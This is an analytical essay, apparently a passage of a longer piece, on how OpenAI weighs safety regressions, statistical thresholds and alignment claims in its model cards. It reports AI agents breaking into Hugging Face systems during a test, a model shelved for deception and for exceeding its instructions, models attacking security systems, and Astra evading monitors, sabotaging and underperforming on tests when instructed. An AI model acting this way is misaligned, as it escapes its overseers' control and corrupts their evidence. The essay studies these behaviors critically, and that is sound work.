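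For sexual content, OpenAI cited safeguards in ChatGPT that work separately from the model. Such safeguards reduce harm, but they don't undo a regression unless the company also strengthens them. Suppose they stop nine in ten violations by either version. On the challenging prompts, users would then see violations in 1.3% of the new version's replies, compared with 0.7% of the old version's. The increase in percentage points is a tenth as large as it would be without the safeguards, but users still see almost twice as many violations.

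The GPT-5 card contains two more reasons for releasing a model despite a regression. The fast version of GPT-5 was significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and on sexually exploitative content, and OpenAI released it with a promise to improve both. OpenAI also pointed out that another of its models, o4-mini, scored about as badly on hate speech. This is a weak defense because it shows only that OpenAI had accepted such a score before. People whose chatbot changed from GPT-4o to GPT-5 still got a model that did worse on hate speech.

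For the exploitative content, OpenAI's researchers read the replies and judged the violations low in severity. This reason is better because it concerns consequences. It would be more convincing if OpenAI had defined low severity before seeing the results, or if people outside the company had read a sample.

OpenAI sometimes acts before it has proof of a problem. In the same card, it classified GPT-5's reasoning version as highly capable in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm, and switched on the extra safeguards as a precaution. But when a safety score fell by an amount that might be noise, uncertainty counted in favor of release. The different treatment makes sense if the worst outcomes of a regression are much less severe than those of a dangerous capability, but that is truer of a change in a model's tone than of a change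 in how it responds to someone who is thinking about suicide.

### A two-point cut-off for health

The GPT-5.3 Instant card includes one explicit threshold, which applies to HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, each graded against its own criteria. OpenAI lists changes in particular behaviors only if they exceed 2 points. The overall score fell by 1.3 points, and the score on the criteria used for this list fell by 0.5, which OpenAI describes as slightly worse performance.

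| Behavior in GPT-5.3 Instant | Change from GPT-5.2 Instant, in points |
|---|---|
| Asking for missing information | +4.4 |
| Hedging when the answer is truly uncertain | +4.0 |
| Accuracy when local healthcare matters but is unclear | −5.5 |
| Handling emergencies, especially asking for context before a referral | −10.1 |

The half-point drop in the average hides a ten-point drop in the model's score for handling emergencies. That drop would just exceed even the 10-point threshold that Ciaperoni and colleagues used for their imaginary medical chatbot. OpenAI's list is useful because it shows the drop in emergency handling.

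The cut-off is the same for every behavior, although an error in an emergency can kill someone and an unnecessary hedge wastes a few seconds. A 1.9-point fall in emergency handling would not have appeared on the list.

In the PDF of the card, OpenAI describes the ten-point fall as "poorer emergency-triage behavior". On the web page, it describes the same fall as poorer behavior "in seeking context before referral", with no mention of emergencies. Readers of the web page are therefore much less likely to see why the fall matters.

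### What "not statistically significant" leaves open

In its card for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, OpenAI writes that the model performs "on par" with GPT-5.4 on challenging prompts and that for most categories, regressions are not statistically significant. Six of the nine scores fell. The drop in the hate score was a false alarm caused by translation requests. The extremism score fell from 1.000 to 0.925, which means GPT-5.5 failed 7.5% of a test that the three earlier versions in the table had passed completely.

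Whether such a fall is significant depends on the number of prompts, which the table doesn't include.

| Prompts in the test (hypothetical) | GPT-5.4 failures | GPT-5.5 failures | p-value | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 3 | 0.24 | No |
| 80 | 0 | 6 | 0.03 | Yes |

The failure rate and the apparent harm are both 7.5% in each row. With 40 prompts, the result would be compatible with no change, but also with a true failure rate of up to about 20% on such prompts, since the 95% interval for 3 failures in 40 is roughly 1.6% to 20%. Taking "not significant" to mean "unchanged" ignores the possibility of that higher rate.

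"On par" is a stronger claim than "not significantly worse". OpenAI would need a non-inferiority test to support it, and a fall of 7.5 points could pass that test only if the margin were very wide.

The phrase "for most categories" implies that the fall in at least one category may have been significant. Apart from the footnote on hate, the published text doesn't identify that category.

Small score drops in several categories can also be informative together, even when none is significant alone. GPT-5.5's failure rate rose from 1.3% to 4.1% on self-harm and from 3.4% to 5.9% on sexual content involving minors. Excluding the hate category, five scores fell and three rose, which is no evidence of a general decline. However, a combined test that used the prompt counts would be more sensitive than eight separate tests.

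Companies could easily fix much of this by publishing, for each category, the number of prompts, the number of failures for each version and the confidence interval for the difference. OpenAI partly does this in its card for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), which adds 95% confidence intervals to a table on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. But for a test with images, OpenAI again says only that a regression on hate was not statistically significant.

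Outsiders also can't track a trait from card to card. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and test sets change, so readers should generally not compare scores across cards. Each card retests a few recent models, so readers can fairly compare the new model only with those. To check for gradual change since GPT-5.1, they would need OpenAI to retest GPT-5.1 for every card.

### Gates before internal use

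Until recently, AI companies made most decisions about a model's behavior just before its public release. In 2026 OpenAI added checks at earlier stages, after its own staff and systems had encountered problems that no pre-release test had revealed.

The first of these cases involved a model trained to work on long tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company gave a limited group of staff access to the model and saw new kinds of failure that its tests had not caught. It withdrew the model, wrote new tests based on those failures, improved the training and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

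A more serious failure followed when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company responded by pausing some of its most advanced training for two weeks, isolating its systems better, and raising its standards for alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers and users intend. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted one of them on August 28.

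GPT-6 Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before OpenAI's staff could use it. OpenAI also restricted its use for a period before making it more widely available inside the company as a coding agent, and paused work that did not comply with the new safeguards.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for such early checks. Testing the final version before release could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model inside an AI company could also run copies of itself without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it sells evaluations and is seeking to work inside AI companies, but the order of events supports the conclusion.

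OpenAI should also be willing to hold a model back on weaker evidence before giving it to staff than at launch. If it holds one back wrongly, staff are somewhat less productive for a while, but customers aren't affected yet. Missing a real problem could still do serious damage, since staff use these agents on the company's own code.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, goes further and argues that companies should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any training run of this kind on their most advanced models. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI treats a safety case as a goal because each new level of AI ability brings behavior that is hard to foresee.

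By November, OpenAI had organized its safeguards around three stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes containing models during research, testing their alignment and monitoring them closely during internal use, and protecting against misuse and misalignment after release.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Jain explained that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. Ray reports that OpenAI would not release the model, but Beaumont (2026), in the Associated Press story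 *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, calls the decision a delay.

Both models had attractive qualities and a behavioral fault, but this time, unlike in April 2025, the fault outweighed the attractive qualities. OpenAI had promised after the GPT-4o episode to make decisions this way. However, deception and unauthorized actions by an agent are a more obvious danger than flattery, so the case doesn't show that OpenAI would now hold back a model for being too agreeable.

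Beaumont reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behavior. Persistence is hard to judge as a single trait because it can lead a coding agent to try a fifth approach after four have failed, which is useful, or to get around a permission check, which is dangerous. As with refusals, it helps to measure two rates, such as how often the model completes difficult tasks within its permissions and how often it exceeds them, so that a better result on the first doesn't hide a worse one on the second.

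### Numbers, words and undisclosed limits

Few of the thresholds behind these decisions are public numbers.

| Decision | What OpenAI has published |
|---|---|
| Which health changes to list (GPT-5.3 Instant) | A number: more than 2 points |
| Which differences in simulated traffic to report (GPT-5.6) | A number: a 10% significance level |
| Whether a model's hacking ability is "Critical" | A definition in words |
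| Whether Astra could go into internal use | A blocking evaluation, announced without a pass mark |
| Whether to release GPT-6.1 Astra | Qualitative reasons: deception and exceeding its instructions |
| Whether personality or sycophancy blocks a launch | A commitment to consider it, without a maximum rate |

OpenAI uses the numbers in the first two rows to decide what to tell its readers, not which models to release. For hacking, it publishes its criteria. It rates a model Critical if, for example, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. People can disagree about whether a model meets that description, but they know what OpenAI is looking for. For alignment, OpenAI reports that it strengthened its "thresholds" after the break-in, but it doesn't give the old or new values.

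One argument for keeping such limits flexible is that, as OpenAI concedes, some behavioral problems can't be perfectly quantified. Ignoring problems that haven't been quantified would repeat the mistake of April 2025. Another argument is that developers might train a model until it just met a published pass mark, whether or not its behavior elsewhere improved.

But a company can set an undisclosed limit after seeing the results, when it already wants to release the model. When a model fails, outsiders cannot tell whether the limit was strict or the model was bad enough to fail a lax one. The company could register its limits with an outside evaluator before testing starts and publish them after the decision. OpenAI did something similar when it registered its forecasts of GPT-5.4's behavior before that model's release.

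### From ordinary tasks to claims about alignment

Companies also use test results to make general claims about a model's character. Transformer, a news site about AI, reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra is "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". In its safety overview, OpenAI claims only that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. It bases this on a new set of alignment tests and on the simulated coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior.

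The evidence doesn't support the broader claim, because the overview compares Astra with OpenAI's own earlier models. Astra could improve on Sol in every test and still behave worse than another company's model.

Critics also object to the narrower claim. Simulated coding tasks measure how often a model oversteps when an employee asks it to fix a bug. In ordinary use, "aligned" covers much more, including how a model would act if it could gain by disobeying and expected nobody to notice. Such situations are rare in everyday coding, so even a million tasks might contain hardly any. On this view, OpenAI should say that Astra scores better on particular tests, without using the word "aligned".

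OpenAI did build tests for more tempting situations. In one set, it gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident had. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. In another set, an automatic reviewer had just rejected a model's action, and Astra never tried to get around the rejection.

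A score of zero could mean that Astra has become more respectful of limits or that it has become better at recognizing a trap. Some critics find a sudden fall to zero more worrying than a partial improvement, since a model that could tell when it would be caught would stop misbehaving in exactly these tests. This argument needs separate evidence that the model can hide its intentions. Without that evidence, high and low rates of misbehavior would both be bad news, and no test could reassure anyone.

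OpenAI has published some evidence of that kind. Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded at sabotage and could underperform on tests without detection. Transformer quotes OpenAI's admission that it would probably be unable to catch the model if it did this covertly. Transformer also reports that Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, is "very worried" that Astra is already doing so on safety-related tasks. Most of the evidence concerns what Astra can do when instructed and doesn't show that it does so unprompted, but it makes a clean test result less reassuring.

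Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, which is the opposite of what would happen if models behaved well only when they suspected a test.

The gap may exist because models misjudge what a test is for. It was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning. In an experiment, telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose substantially improved its results, and telling it a wrong purpose made them substantially worse.

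The tests overstated how much those six models misbehave in ordinary use. They may also mislead when used to compare versions, because a new version could score better by being better at predicting what the testers want to see. This may explain some of Astra's advantage over Sol. Real-use data can't establish what a model would do unobserved either, because researchers can compare only the behavior they can observe.

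OpenAI accepts part of the criticism. Six days after releasing Astra, it revised the system card to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh that absence against the remaining failures and the signs that Astra recognizes tests. OpenAI also monitors Astra in use instead of relying on the model's alignment alone, and accepts that monitoring will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. *Transformer* acknowledges that the results suggest Astra is better aligned than earlier models.

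The company also has a practical reason to keep publishing such results. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) argues that nobody can claim progress in alignment without measuring it. The article describes combining fixed tests with monitoring and attempts to provoke bad behavior, and discusses the limits of each. Tests on routine tasks are also useful in themselves. If Astra deletes files or exceeds its permissions half as often as Sol, its users are better off whatever it might do in situations they never meet, though it would be a mistake to treat that result as evidence about those situations.

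In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026), the research organization Transluce describes a six-week project in which its staff will work at OpenAI's offices and examine how well the company's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and attempts to game the grading. Transluce will share its conclusions with OpenAI and the public.
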